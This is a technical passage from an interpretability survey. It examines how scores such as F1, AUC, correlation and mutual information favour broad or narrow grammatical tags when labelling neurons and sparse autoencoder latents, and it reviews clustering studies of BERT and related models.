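The AUC and correlation here use only whether the unit is active, not how strongly. For both units, F1 is highest for the right label. It is 0.46 both for unit A on NOUN, where the label is too broad, and for unit B on NNS, where the label is too narrow, so precision and recall are needed to tell these errors apart.

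### Precision and recall

Merging labels can add hits (active tokens that carry the label) but cannot change the number of active tokens. Precision is hits divided by active tokens, so merging can only raise it or leave it the same, and splitting can only lower it or leave it the same. A label that covers the whole text has a precision of 1 for any unit, so a researcher who picks labels by precision alone will always end up with the broadest one.

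Recall works differently. Suppose the unit is active on a of the n tokens of one tag and on b of the m tokens of another. The recall of the merged label is

$$\frac{a+b}{n+m}=\frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{a}{n}+\frac{m}{n+m}\cdot\frac{b}{m}$$

When two tags are merged, the recall for the merged tag is the average of their separate recalls, weighted by the number of words with each tag. For example, unit A has a recall of 0.92 on 60 plural nouns and 0.02 on 130 singular nouns, so its recall on the merged tag is 0.31. Because an average can't exceed the highest value in it, a merged tag can't have higher recall than the best single tag, and recall alone favours the finest tags available.

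*SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for explaining latents, describes a latent whose grammatical label was too broad. The latent had earlier been explained as responding to third-person singular verbs, roughly the Penn tag VBZ. It actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written to fit the earlier explanation failed to activate it. If a tagger labels "Hates" as VBZ in those titles, the latent's precision against VBZ will be close to perfect, but its recall will be close to zero because nearly all third-person singular verbs leave it inactive.

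### The merging rule for F1 and IoU

F1 combines precision and recall, so a merge can move it either way. If the unit is active on f tokens in the whole text, then F1 for the first tag is

$$F1=\frac{2a}{f+n}$$

Adding the second tag changes it to

$$F1'=\frac{2(a+b)}{f+n+m}$$

Multiplying out, F1′ is larger than F1 exactly when b(f + n) > am, which rearranges to

$$\frac{b}{m}>\frac{a}{f+n}=\frac{F1}{2}$$

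If the unit is active on b of the added tag's m tokens, its hit rate on that tag is b/m. A merge raises F1 exactly when this hit rate is more than half the current F1. IoU rises under the same condition. In terms of IoU, the ratio of hits to misses on the added tag must exceed the current IoU, so b/(m − b) > IoU.

For unit B and the label NN, F1 is 0.79, so adding a tag raises F1 only if the unit's hit rate on that tag exceeds 0.39. Its hit rate on NNS is 0.92, and merging NN with NNS raises F1 to 0.96. For unit A and the label NNS, the threshold is 0.46, but the hit rate on NN is only 0.02, so the merge lowers F1 to 0.46. Extending NNS to Number=Plur adds 40 tokens with a hit rate of 0.05, which is also below the threshold. F1 falls only to 0.71 because this merge adds fewer tokens than merging with NN.

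The same rule applies in reverse to splitting. Removing part of a label raises F1 exactly when the hit rate on that part is less than half the current F1.

The threshold is half the current F1, and F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold is never above one half. Any tag on which a unit is active more than half the time therefore belongs in its best label. To find the best combination of tags, the researcher ranks them by hit rate, starts with the highest, and keeps adding the next one until its hit rate is no longer above the threshold. This takes at most 35 merges for the 36 Penn word tags, which have about 69 billion possible combinations. The method works because Penn tags do not overlap. With overlapping labels, such as NOUN and Number=Plur, only the tokens that the second label adds should count towards its hit rate.

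Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a matching result for classifiers. Given a well-calibrated probability for each example, F1 is highest when the classifier predicts the label wherever its probability is at least half the maximum F1. The same mathematics applies when choosing a label for a fixed unit instead of predictions for fixed labels, because swapping labels and predictions leaves F1 unchanged.

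### Why weak units get broad labels

The lower a unit's F1 for a tag, the lower the hit rate another tag needs before merging them raises the score.

Suppose unit C is active on 100 of the 1,000 tokens, so its average rate is 10%. Its hit rate on plural nouns is 20%, twice the average, and it is close to average on everything else. The table adds one tag at a time, in order of hit rate.

| Tag added | Tokens | Hits | Hit rate | F1 of the merged label | Correlation |
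|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 60 | 12 | 20% | 0.15 | 0.084 |
| Singular nouns | 130 | 16 | 12% | 0.19 | 0.076 |
| Verbs | 110 | 12 | 11% | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| All other tokens | 700 | 60 | 9% | 0.18 | undefined |

The best label for unit C by F1 is "noun or verb", even though the unit's only notable feature is a mild preference for plural nouns. Adding verbs raises the score even though the unit's hit rate on them is barely above its average. In the extreme case, a unit that is active at random gets its highest expected F1 from a label that covers every token. Similarly, Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no information about a label maximises its expected F1 by predicting that label for every example, however rare the label is. They consider this behaviour undesirable, since most labels are rare.

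This matters when a paper reports that units "prefer" coarse tags. If the F1 scores are around 0.2, the preference may come from how F1 is calculated, and the paper needs a comparison with chance before treating it as evidence about the units. At scores around 0.9 the drift is not a concern, because an added tag needs a hit rate of at least 45% to raise the score.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, ran a search that merged labels with OR, AND and NOT, and kept the formula with the highest IoU. On 512 units of an image classifier, the mean IoU was 0.059 with a single label and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. Some of this gain was real. One unit's best single label was "bullring", but longer formulas added pitches, courts and baseball fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17. The unit turned out to respond to sports fields in general, and because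 the annotation had no such category, only a merge could describe it. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

Mu and Andreas also studied an older kind of network, a BiLSTM-based model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. The labels included Penn tags and the 2,000 most common words, and each applied to a whole pair of sentences, as in "the first sentence contains an NN". For one unit, the search joined NN with NNS and excluded a few words. This formula had an IoU of 0.586, while those for the other three units shown beside it had IoUs between 0.118 and 0.239. Mu and Andreas nevertheless marked the unit "unclear" and counted it among those that the labels do not explain well. Almost any sentence contains a noun, so the formula probably covered nearly every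 pair. A unit that is active on most pairs will have a high IoU with such a formula, whatever the unit responds to.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. They recommend reporting several scores, including equivalents of precision and recall. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that the highest achievable IoU would approach 1 if formulas had no length limit, and that the usual limit is about three labels. Very fine tags have a similar effect. If every token had its own tag, some combination of tags would fit any unit perfectly, so the match would be meaningless.

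### Why AUC changes little when a label is too narrow

Unit B is active on nearly all common nouns, both singular and plural. Testing it against NNS (plural nouns) instead of NOUN cuts its F1 from 0.96 to 0.46 but its AUC only from 0.96 to 0.89, because the two scores count singular nouns (NN) differently.

AUC compares tokens that have the tag with tokens that do not. For NNS, 940 tokens lack the tag, of which 130 are singular nouns and 810 are not nouns at all. The AUC is the average of two separate comparisons, weighted by these numbers:

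$$0.89\approx\frac{130}{940}\times 0.49+\frac{810}{940}\times 0.96$$

Unit B cannot distinguish plural nouns from singular ones, with an AUC on nouns alone of 0.49, about chance. This has a limited effect on its AUC over all tokens, because singular nouns are only 14% of the tokens without the tag and the unit separates plural nouns well from the other 86%. Precision and F1 fall so far because precision is calculated over the unit's 180 active tokens, 122 of which are singular nouns.

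The effect is larger for tags with rare siblings. If siblings make up 1% of the tokens without the tag, a unit that responds to them exactly as it responds to the tag can still have an AUC of 0.995. So a unit with a high AUC for a fine tag such as "superlative adjective" may in fact respond to every adjective with a comparative or superlative ending.

A label that is too broad lowers AUC much more than one that is too narrow. For unit A, 130 of the 190 tokens tagged NOUN are singular nouns, and the unit is inactive on nearly all of those 130. With this label, its AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.65.

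Choosing labels by AUC therefore tends to produce narrow ones. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) observed this in image models. Its method searches for the label, or combination of labels, with the highest AUC for each unit. Without restrictions, the search typically returned a single class that covered a small share of the images. The paper addressed this by setting a minimum share that a label must cover, which gives broader labels with somewhat lower AUC.

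### Correlation, and the size of activations

Correlation also responds to both kinds of error, but its threshold for a merge takes account of how active the unit is overall. If q is the unit's average rate over the whole text, h its hit rate on the current label and p the label's prevalence, the correlation between activity and label is

$$r=\frac{h-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Merging makes p larger, which raises r. If the added tag has a lower hit rate, merging also makes h smaller, which lowers r. For a rare label and a small addition, the two effects balance when the added tag's hit rate is halfway between q and h. The balance point is slightly lower for a larger addition. For example, it is 41% of the way from q to h if the two tags are rare and equally common. The same rule holds for activations of any size, with mean activations in place of rates.

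The next table compares the scores, using unit C with NNS as its current label.

| Score | A small merge raises it if the hit rate on the added tag is above | Threshold for unit C |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | zero | 0% |
| F1 and IoU | half the current F1 | 7.5% |
| Correlation | about halfway between the unit's average rate and its current hit rate | 15% |
| AUC | nearly the current hit rate, if the label is rare | 19% |
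| Recall | the current hit rate | 20% |

Unit C's average rate is 10%, so the F1 threshold lies below its rate on ordinary tokens. The correlation threshold is always above the average rate if the label is rare and the unit is more active on it than elsewhere. This is why unit C's correlation falls slightly with each merge, from 0.084 to 0.073, while its F1 rises. For a unit that fits its label well, the two thresholds are similar and the scores usually agree.

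F1 also depends on the activation threshold, which alone can decide whether a fine or a coarse tag scores higher. Suppose a unit activates at 3 on plural nouns, 1 on singular nouns and 0 on everything else. It matches NNS perfectly with a threshold of 2 and NOUN perfectly with a threshold of 0.5. AUC is 1.00 for both labels. The correlation is 0.90 for NNS and 0.84 for NOUN, because neither label describes the unit completely. La Rosa and colleagues found that lowering the threshold in an image model favoured some categories of label over others.

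Some studies count a unit as active only on a fixed top share of its activations, which favours labels that cover about the same share of tokens. Mu and Andreas used the top 0.5% for their image classifier. Common nouns make up about 17% of the English Web Treebank, so if a unit counts as active on only 0.5% of tokens, its IoU with NOUN cannot exceed 0.03, even if every one of those tokens is a noun. A rare tag could score far higher. Anyone comparing coarse and fine tags with such a threshold should check whether the result holds at other shares.

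### Mutual information

Mutual information has a fixed direction when one multi-class label set nests inside another. The data-processing inequality is a theorem stating that no processing of a signal can add information about where it came from. If each fine tag H determines a coarse tag C, then turning H into C is a form of processing, and for any unit A

$$I(A;C)\le I(A;H)$$

The amount lost by merging is I(A;H|C), the information that the fine tag gives about the unit once the coarse tag is known. It is zero only if the unit behaves the same way on all the siblings within each coarse tag. For the two noun detectors, the values in bits are:

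| Label | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-class: NN, NNS or neither | 0.262 | 0.583 |
| NOUN or not | 0.139 | 0.583 |
| NNS or not | 0.258 | 0.124 |
| NN or not | 0.003 | 0.329 |

Splitting NOUN into singular and plural adds 0.123 bits to the multi-class score for unit A and 0.0002 bits for unit B. The score rises for both, so a rise alone is not evidence that a unit follows the finer distinction. The size of the rise is informative, though a small gain can also come from chance variation in the sample.

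The inequality gives no ordering between one-vs-rest indicators, because neither indicator determines the other. A token that is not a plural noun may still be a noun, and a noun may or may not be plural. NNS has the higher mutual information for unit A, and NOUN has the higher for unit B. Both indicators are merged versions of the three-way label, so neither can have higher mutual information than that label. Either level can therefore score higher when a paper reports mutual information for one-vs-rest indicators, but with nested multi-class labels the finer level always scores at least as high.

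### Tests with missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues examined whether common scores fall when a label is wrong. They collected 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies of units, and put each through two tests. Both start with a label that fits the unit:

- The missing-labels test changes a random half of the label's ones to zeros, which makes the label too narrow.
- The extra-labels test changes random zeros to ones until the label covers about twice as many inputs, which makes it too broad.

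A reliable score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a fall if it was larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a score if it fell in more than 90% of cases in every test. They used units from image and language models, plus an idealised unit that matches its label exactly. For an idealised unit that is active on 1% of inputs, the scores change as follows:

| Score | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
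|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision failed the extra-labels test, so it cannot show that a label is too broad, and recall failed the missing-labels test, so it cannot show that a label is too narrow. The paper uses the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round. AUC failed the missing-labels test when the tag counts as the truth, as it does here, and the extra-labels test when the unit's activity does. Accuracy failed both tests because most inputs neither carry the label nor activate the unit, and these inputs dominate the score.

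The experiment used two sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The units were the outputs that predict the 500 most common tokens, and the correct label for each was the token itself. With half the labels missing, AUC fell for only 34% of the units in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, while F1 fell for 99% and 98%. AUC's weakness comes from its formula rather than from GPT-2, so there is little reason to expect different results with a newer model.

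The problem is worse for rare labels. For the idealised unit, removing a label from half its inputs lowers AUC by 0.026 if the label originally covered 10% of all inputs, by 0.0025 at 1%, and by 0.0003 at 0.1%. F1 falls by a third in all three cases. Fine tags are rarer than the coarse tags that contain them, so AUC is less sensitive to overly narrow labels when the tag set is finer.

Merging or splitting real tags differs from making these random changes. For example, merging NNS with NN adds singular nouns, which are not a random sample of the tokens that lack the tag NNS. Oikarinen and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the tests on an image classifier, replacing each label with a narrower or broader one from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. They got nearly the same results. Grammatical tags could still give different results, especially where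 a unit responds to some tags within a broader category and not others.

Passing the test also doesn't rule out the drift towards broad labels. Adding random tokens to a label raises F1 when the unit's activation rate on tokens outside the label exceeds half the current F1. Oikarinen and colleagues derived this condition, which is the same as the merging rule. Strong units rarely meet it, but weak ones can. For example, unit C is active on 9.4% of the tokens that are not plural nouns (NNS), and half its F1 for NNS is 7.5%. Doubling the size of the NNS label by adding random tokens would raise the unit's F1 from 0.15 to 0.16 on average but lower its correlation from 0.084 to about 0.058, so correlation is the safer choice for units with low scores.

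Correlation also did best in a second experiment, which measured how well each score picks out the correct label for units with a known function. Over ten set-ups, its average rank among 17 scores was 1.6, compared with 6.7 for F1 and IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that F1 and IoU lose information when a threshold reduces activations to on or off, and that no single threshold suits every unit. They caution that most of the units came from output layers and that units in hidden layers may differ. Cosine similarity came second, but it failed when they added a constant to every activation, which does not affect correlation.

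Even correlation fails on the wrong sample. To save effort, many studies of latents score an explanation on a mixture of strongly activating inputs and random ones. With 25 of each, correlation failed the extra-labels test. The unit is active on every input in the first half, and the random half contains few examples of any rare label, so the sample has few inputs that an overly broad label covers but the unit doesn't respond to. On such a sample, the latent for "Hates" could look like a good match for VBZ. Continuous text would include the many other third-person singular verbs on which the latent stays inactive.

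## Experiments that compared coarse and fine tags on the same model

Few researchers have compared coarse and fine tags on the same model. Three published comparisons do so, all on models from 2020 or earlier. Two cluster a model's word representations and count how many clusters match a tag. The third measures how similar a language model is to networks trained on different tag sets. None scores individual neurons, so they give only indirect evidence about what units encode.

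### Clusters of word representations

BERT turns each word of a sentence into a list of 768 numbers that depends on the words around it. If the model treats two words alike, their lists should be similar, so researchers can look for the model's own categories by grouping similar lists, without first choosing a tag set.

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, ran BERT on 250,000 sentences of news text, about 5 million tokens. Their clustering method starts with each token in a separate cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. They stopped it at 1,000 clusters. The method needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 tokens, so they cut the sample to about 210,000. They dropped closed-class words (such as prepositions and pronouns), words that occur only once, and words that occur more than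 10 times.

A tagger trained on the Penn Treebank labelled every token. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as aligned with a tag if at least 90% of its tokens had that tag. In BERT's last layer, 297 of the 1,000 clusters aligned with a Penn tag. When they merged the Penn tags into nine coarse tags, about 500 clusters aligned with a tag. They concluded that BERT has learned coarser categories and does not strictly follow the fine ones. One cluster that matched no Penn tag contained verbs in several forms, and another contained singular and plural nouns for foods and plants.

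Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), largely the same team, repeated the comparison on seven models in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*. They again used 1,000 clusters and a 90% threshold, but averaged over all layers. Unlike Dalvi and colleagues, they list their coarse tags. Nine coarse tags (noun, verb, adjective, adverb, pronoun, determiner, preposition, conjunction and number) replace 27 Penn tags, and the other Penn tags, including those for modals and punctuation, stay as they are, for a total of 27 tags. They also merged 73 semantic tags, such as "person" or "day of week", into 15. The table gives the share of clusters aligned with some tag.

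| Model | Penn tags | Coarse tags | Rise (points) | Semantic tags | Coarse semantic tags | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 13% | 42% | 29 | 7% | 15% | 8 |
| BERT, uncased | 16% | 43% | 27 | 9% | 18% | 9 |
| Multilingual BERT | 26% | 53% | 27 | 16% | 26% | 10 |
| RoBERTa | 18% | 43% | 25 | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| ALBERT | 17% | 42% | 25 | 9% | 17% | 8 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 24% | 47% | 23 | 11% | 21% | 10 |
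| XLNet | 17% | 39% | 22 | 10% | 18% | 8 |

The 13% for cased BERT is not comparable with the earlier 30%, because the layers and the choice of words both differ. (Anyone reimplementing the method should also note that the printed formula divides by the number of words with the tag, which would give recall. The paper's examples make clear that it means the share of the cluster's words that have the tag.)

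### Why the count had to rise

A cluster's precision for a tag is the share of its tokens that carry the tag, just as a unit's precision is the share of its active tokens that do. Merging tags never lowers this share, so every cluster that passes the threshold with fine tags also passes with coarse ones. The number of aligned clusters therefore cannot fall, whichever tags are merged and whatever the model has learned. If all words had the same tag, all 1,000 clusters would be aligned.

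The increase from 30% to 50% is evidence about BERT only if merging related tags raises the count more than merging unrelated ones. An invented example with four tags and six clusters shows how to check this. Four tags can form two pairs in three ways, and only one of these pairs each tag with a related one. Each cell in the last four columns gives the percentage of the cluster that has its most common label.

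| Cluster | NN / NNS / VB / VBD | No merge | NN+NNS, VB+VBD | NN+VB, NNS+VBD | NN+VBD, NNS+VB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 / 3 / 2 / 0 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| 2 | 55 / 43 / 2 / 0 | 55 | 98 | 57 | 55 |
| 3 | 40 / 56 / 4 / 0 | 56 | 96 | 56 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 / 0 / 50 / 48 | 50 | 98 | 52 | 50 |
| 5 | 52 / 3 / 45 / 0 | 52 | 55 | 97 | 52 |
| 6 | 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 30 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| Clusters at 90% or more | | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

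The sibling merge raises the count from 1 to 4, while the other two merges give 2 and 1. This difference would be evidence that the clusters group words by coarse part of speech. If all three merges had given 4, the rise would not be evidence about grammar.

A full tag set allows too many merges to try them all, so a researcher would draw perhaps a thousand at random, each with the same number and sizes of groups as the real merge. The groups should also cover similar shares of the tokens. Otherwise, some random merges would join only a few rare tags and change almost nothing, and the real merge would beat them just because nouns and verbs are common.

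Neither paper reports such a comparison. The closest thing is a count by Sajjad and colleagues of how many Penn tags, regardless of which ones, make up 90% of a cluster. In cased BERT, one tag is enough for 13% of the clusters, two for another 11%, three for 14%, and four to six for 9%, which adds up to 47%. The coarse tags cover 42% of the clusters, and none of them combines more than six Penn tags. So if both analyses count clusters in the same way, most of the BERT clusters with two to six tags contain only Penn tags that share a coarse tag, compared with about half in XLM-RoBERTa.

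This supports Dalvi and colleagues' conclusion only weakly. By this count, 53% of BERT's clusters would need more than six tags, which is hard to believe, since each cluster groups words that the model represents similarly. The count probably involved a further condition that is missing from the paper.

The choice of words also affects how much alignment rises when tags are merged. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs each have several Penn tags, while coordinating conjunctions and modals have one each. By removing closed-class words, Dalvi and colleagues kept mostly words from classes with several tags, where merging helps most. A cluster containing only "and" and "or" would have aligned at both levels and made the difference between them smaller. Sajjad and colleagues used at most 10 occurrences of each word, which has a similar effect because English has few closed-class words, each repeated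 often.

The number of clusters also matters, because more clusters means smaller ones. Sajjad and colleagues warn that very small clusters produce high but meaningless scores. For example, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective". Small clusters can also match a fine tag by chance. About 76% of common nouns in the English Web Treebank are singular, so if a cluster held ten nouns drawn at random, at least nine would be singular 27% of the time. The cluster would then count as aligned with NN even though grammatical number played no part in forming it. With 200 random nouns, the chance is practically zero, but a real cluster may repeat the same words many times and so behave like a much smaller sample. To guard against this, Durrani and colleagues counted only clusters with more than five different words.

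### Clusters narrower than any tag

Even if the coarse tags passed a random-merge test, that would not show that BERT has a cluster for nouns as a whole. The clusters average 210 tokens, so one that contains only nouns still holds a tiny fraction of the nouns in the sample. Its precision for NOUN is high but its recall is very low, and the 90% rule does not measure recall.

Dalvi and colleagues found one cluster of decimal numbers used as percentages, as in "9.6%", and another used for sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". Both count as aligned with CD, the Penn tag for cardinal numbers, even though BERT separates the two uses. The clustering method had placed them next to each other, so one more step would have joined them. Dalvi and colleagues warn that treating all numbers as one category may be uninformative or even misleading. Merging tags would not have revealed this distinction,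 because CD was already too coarse.

Three people also examined 279 randomly chosen clusters and described what the words in each had in common. They found 243 of the clusters meaningful. Of their 174 distinct labels, 152 concerned meaning and only 10 concerned grammar. Some clusters did follow a fine grammatical category, such as superlative adjectives ending in "-est" or third-person singular verbs in the present tense. Others, such as those of land animals, weather disasters or German surnames, were much narrower than any part of speech.

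This suggests another explanation for the mixed verb clusters. A cluster of cooking verbs in all their forms matches VERB and no finer tag, but its words have cooking in common. The cluster is evidence that meaning mattered more than tense in forming it, but only weak evidence that BERT represents "verb" as a category.

The annotators judged that 142 of the 187 clusters with a suitable neighbour (76%) also formed a meaningful group when combined with that neighbour. The same representations therefore support several levels of detail, and the level a researcher sees depends largely on the number of clusters.

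In a small experiment, Dalvi and colleagues compared a broad category with a narrow one inside it. They looked for the smallest set of neurons from which a classifier could recognise each. The classifier needed 74 neurons for names of people in general and 19 for Muslim names, which had emerged as a separate cluster. This fits the suspicion that Sellam and colleagues' count of 372 units for verbs is partly due to how broad the label is. Dalvi and colleagues call their experiment preliminary, and the two categories came from different datasets, so the difference may have other causes.

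### Similarity between a language model and two kinds of tagger

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, compared a language model's activations with those of two networks, one trained to predict UPOS tags and the other Penn tags. If a language model encodes parts of speech, its activations should resemble those of a network trained to predict them.

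The language model was an LSTM with two recurrent layers, which they trained to predict the next word on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia. The taggers were smaller LSTMs. To compare a layer of the language model with a layer of a tagger, they used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which works as follows:

1. Run both networks on the same N tokens and record the activations. This gives two tables, A and B, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron.
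2. Reduce each table by singular value decomposition, which replaces the neurons with a smaller number of combined dimensions. Saphra and Lopez kept enough dimensions to retain 99% of the variance. Call the reduced tables A′ and B′.
3. Find the weights w and v for which the weighted sums of the two tables' columns correlate most strongly over the tokens:

$$\rho=\max_{w,\,v}\ \operatorname{corr}(A'w,\;B'v)$$

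4. Find further pairs of weighted sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and average the correlations to get a score between 0 and 1.

The method can match a single neuron that tracks nouns in the tagger with, say, fifty neurons that jointly track them in the language model. A high score therefore does not show that any single neuron tracks a tag.

In practice the score stays well below 1. Two language models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights scored about 0.64. Saphra and Lopez took this as the realistic maximum and trained taggers on randomly shuffled labels to get a lower limit.

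They trained two versions of each tagger. One predicts the next word's tag, which is close to the language model's own task, and the other labels the word it has just read. They also included semantic tags at two levels of detail. The table gives the taggers' accuracy.

| Tag set | Categories | Training text | Next word's tag | Current word's tag | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPOS | 17 | Wikipedia | 50% | 93% | 21% |
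| Penn | 36 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 51% | 95% | 14% |
| Semantic, coarse | 14 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 55% | 91% | 22% |
| Semantic, fine | 67 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 50% | 88% | 17% |

The UPOS tagger was the most similar to the language model in the recurrent layers when the taggers predicted the next word's tag. When they labelled the current word instead, the UPOS tagger's similarity fell sharply and the Penn tagger was the most similar.

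The experiment can't establish that the model represents the coming word coarsely and the current word finely, because the two tag sets came with different texts and different annotation. spaCy, an automatic tagger, produced the UPOS tags on 100 long Wikipedia articles from the language model's own training data. The Penn tags came from the Groningen Meaning Bank, a separate collection that Saphra and Lopez describe as human-annotated. They acknowledge that the overlap with the training data may make the UPOS tagger look more similar to the language model. The interpretation is still plausible, because a model can often predict that a noun is coming without predicting whether it will be plural, whereas the ending of the current word is already in its input.

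The two tasks also seem not to have been equally hard. The Penn tagger, with 36 tags, was slightly more accurate in both versions than the tagger with 17. On the same text, the 17 tags should be easier to predict, since a correct fine tag nearly always determines the coarse one.

The UPOS tagger had the advantage of familiar text in both versions, which alone does not obviously explain why the order reversed. But familiar text could matter more for guessing the next word, which depends on the text's style and subject, than for labelling a word already seen. The semantic taggers' results also support this explanation, because the changes in similarity followed the training text rather than the granularity of the tags. When the task changed to the current word, similarity often rose slightly for all three taggers trained on the Groningen text, including the one with only 14 coarse tags, and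 fell only for the Wikipedia tagger.

Saphra and Lopez checked whether the test text mattered by measuring similarity on Groningen text as well as on Wikipedia. Scores on the Groningen text were generally higher, but the curves had much the same shape. This check does not rule out an effect from the difference in training text. A cleaner experiment would train both taggers on one text with both sets of tags, which is easy to produce because spaCy's English models output Penn-style tags alongside UPOS.

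### Models trained to assign the tags

Some later figures appear to show that clusters follow fine tags very closely. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) report in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* that 87% of last-layer clusters in BERT, 83% in RoBERTa and 86% in XLM-RoBERTa match a single part-of-speech tag. They used 44 Penn tags, 600 clusters and a 90% threshold, a criterion close to that of Dalvi and colleagues, who found 30%.

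Yu and colleagues, however, had first fine-tuned these models to assign Penn tags. They expected the last layer to separate the tags and used the result to check that their clustering worked. The figures therefore don't show what a language model learns from ordinary text.

Durrani and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning, with a stricter threshold of 95%. In ordinary BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a Penn tag. The figure rose to about 84% after they fine-tuned the model on part-of-speech tagging, and fell below 5% in the final layers after fine-tuning on sentiment classification. How closely a network's clusters match fine tags can therefore depend on the task it was last trained on.

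Some mixed clusters remained even in the models trained on Penn tags. Yu and colleagues describe one that combines country-related adjectives and proper nouns, such as "Swedish" and "Sweden". Merging sibling tags would not give these words a shared tag, because adjectives and proper nouns have different coarse tags too.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

A brief search found no study that repeats these comparisons on a model from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. Recent studies of grammar in language models mostly use tags at only one level of detail. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* studies Llama-3-8B latents and uses universal tags. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) studies Pythia and OPT-BabyLM models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and takes its parts of speech from six English treebanks in the Universal Dependencies format, totaling 706,323 words.

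*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) uses still coarser labels. It trains probes to tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart, as part of a study of a training method called concept augmentation. Applying the method to verbs gave the most consistent gains on later tasks, but the probes did not become correspondingly better at separating the three classes. A probe with one label for all verbs could not have detected a change in how the models distinguish tenses or participles, so a finer tag set might have given a different result.

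The closest recent parallel, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), studies emotion instead of grammar. It compares 28 fine emotion labels with broader groupings in seven models. The paper cautions that better results with coarse labels do not by themselves show that a model represents emotion more strongly at that level, so it also clusters the models' representations and scores the clusters with adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A four-way grouping by sentiment needed only two to four clusters, while agreement with the 28 labels kept rising as the number of clusters grew.

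Part of that pattern probably comes from the score, which tends to be higher when there are about as many clusters as labels. For parts of speech, adjusted mutual information with 1,000 clusters would therefore tend to favour the 45 Penn tags over nine coarse ones, whereas the 90% rule has the opposite bias. A fair comparison would have to vary the number of clusters as well as the tag set.

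## Coarse tags tested against sparse autoencoder latents

The clustering studies and the comparison with taggers looked at whole layers. Since 2025, a few studies have instead tested grammatical tags on sparse autoencoder latents, where granularity is harder to ignore. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, but whoever trains a sparse autoencoder chooses the size of its dictionary, the set of latents it learns. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents, so the same layer can appear to follow coarse tags in one dictionary and fine tags in another.

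### Feature splitting and absorption

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation to explain feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one latent for all punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks and none for punctuation in general. The comma latent would match the Penn tag for commas but have low recall on the universal tag PUNCT.

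Absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over part of a general one's function, is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a latent from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. It is active on tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but not on the word "short". Another latent, for "short" in its various spellings, is active there instead. After they removed the "starts with S" component from this second latent, switching it off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

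This happens because training rewards a sparse autoencoder for keeping few latents active. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two directions, one for the initial letter and one for the word. Rebuilding that sum from separate latents requires two active latents. If the latent for "short" supplies both directions, the latent for the initial letter can stay at zero with no loss of accuracy. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and training penalizes total activation, the penalty falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

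A sparse autoencoder can activate one fewer latent on "short" because the word always starts with "s". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the general feature did not activate whenever the narrow one was present. Grammatical categories have the same structure, since every plural noun is a noun.

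The next table shows the effect on scores for the invented text of 1,000 tokens, which has 130 singular and 60 plural nouns. Ten of the singular nouns are the word "time".

| The latent is active on | Precision for NOUN | Recall for NOUN | F1 for NOUN | Best F1 for a Penn tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 (NN) |
| Singular nouns | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 1.00 (NN) |
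| Plural nouns | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.00 (NNS) |
| All nouns except "time" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.77 (NN) |
| Only "time" | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 (NN) |

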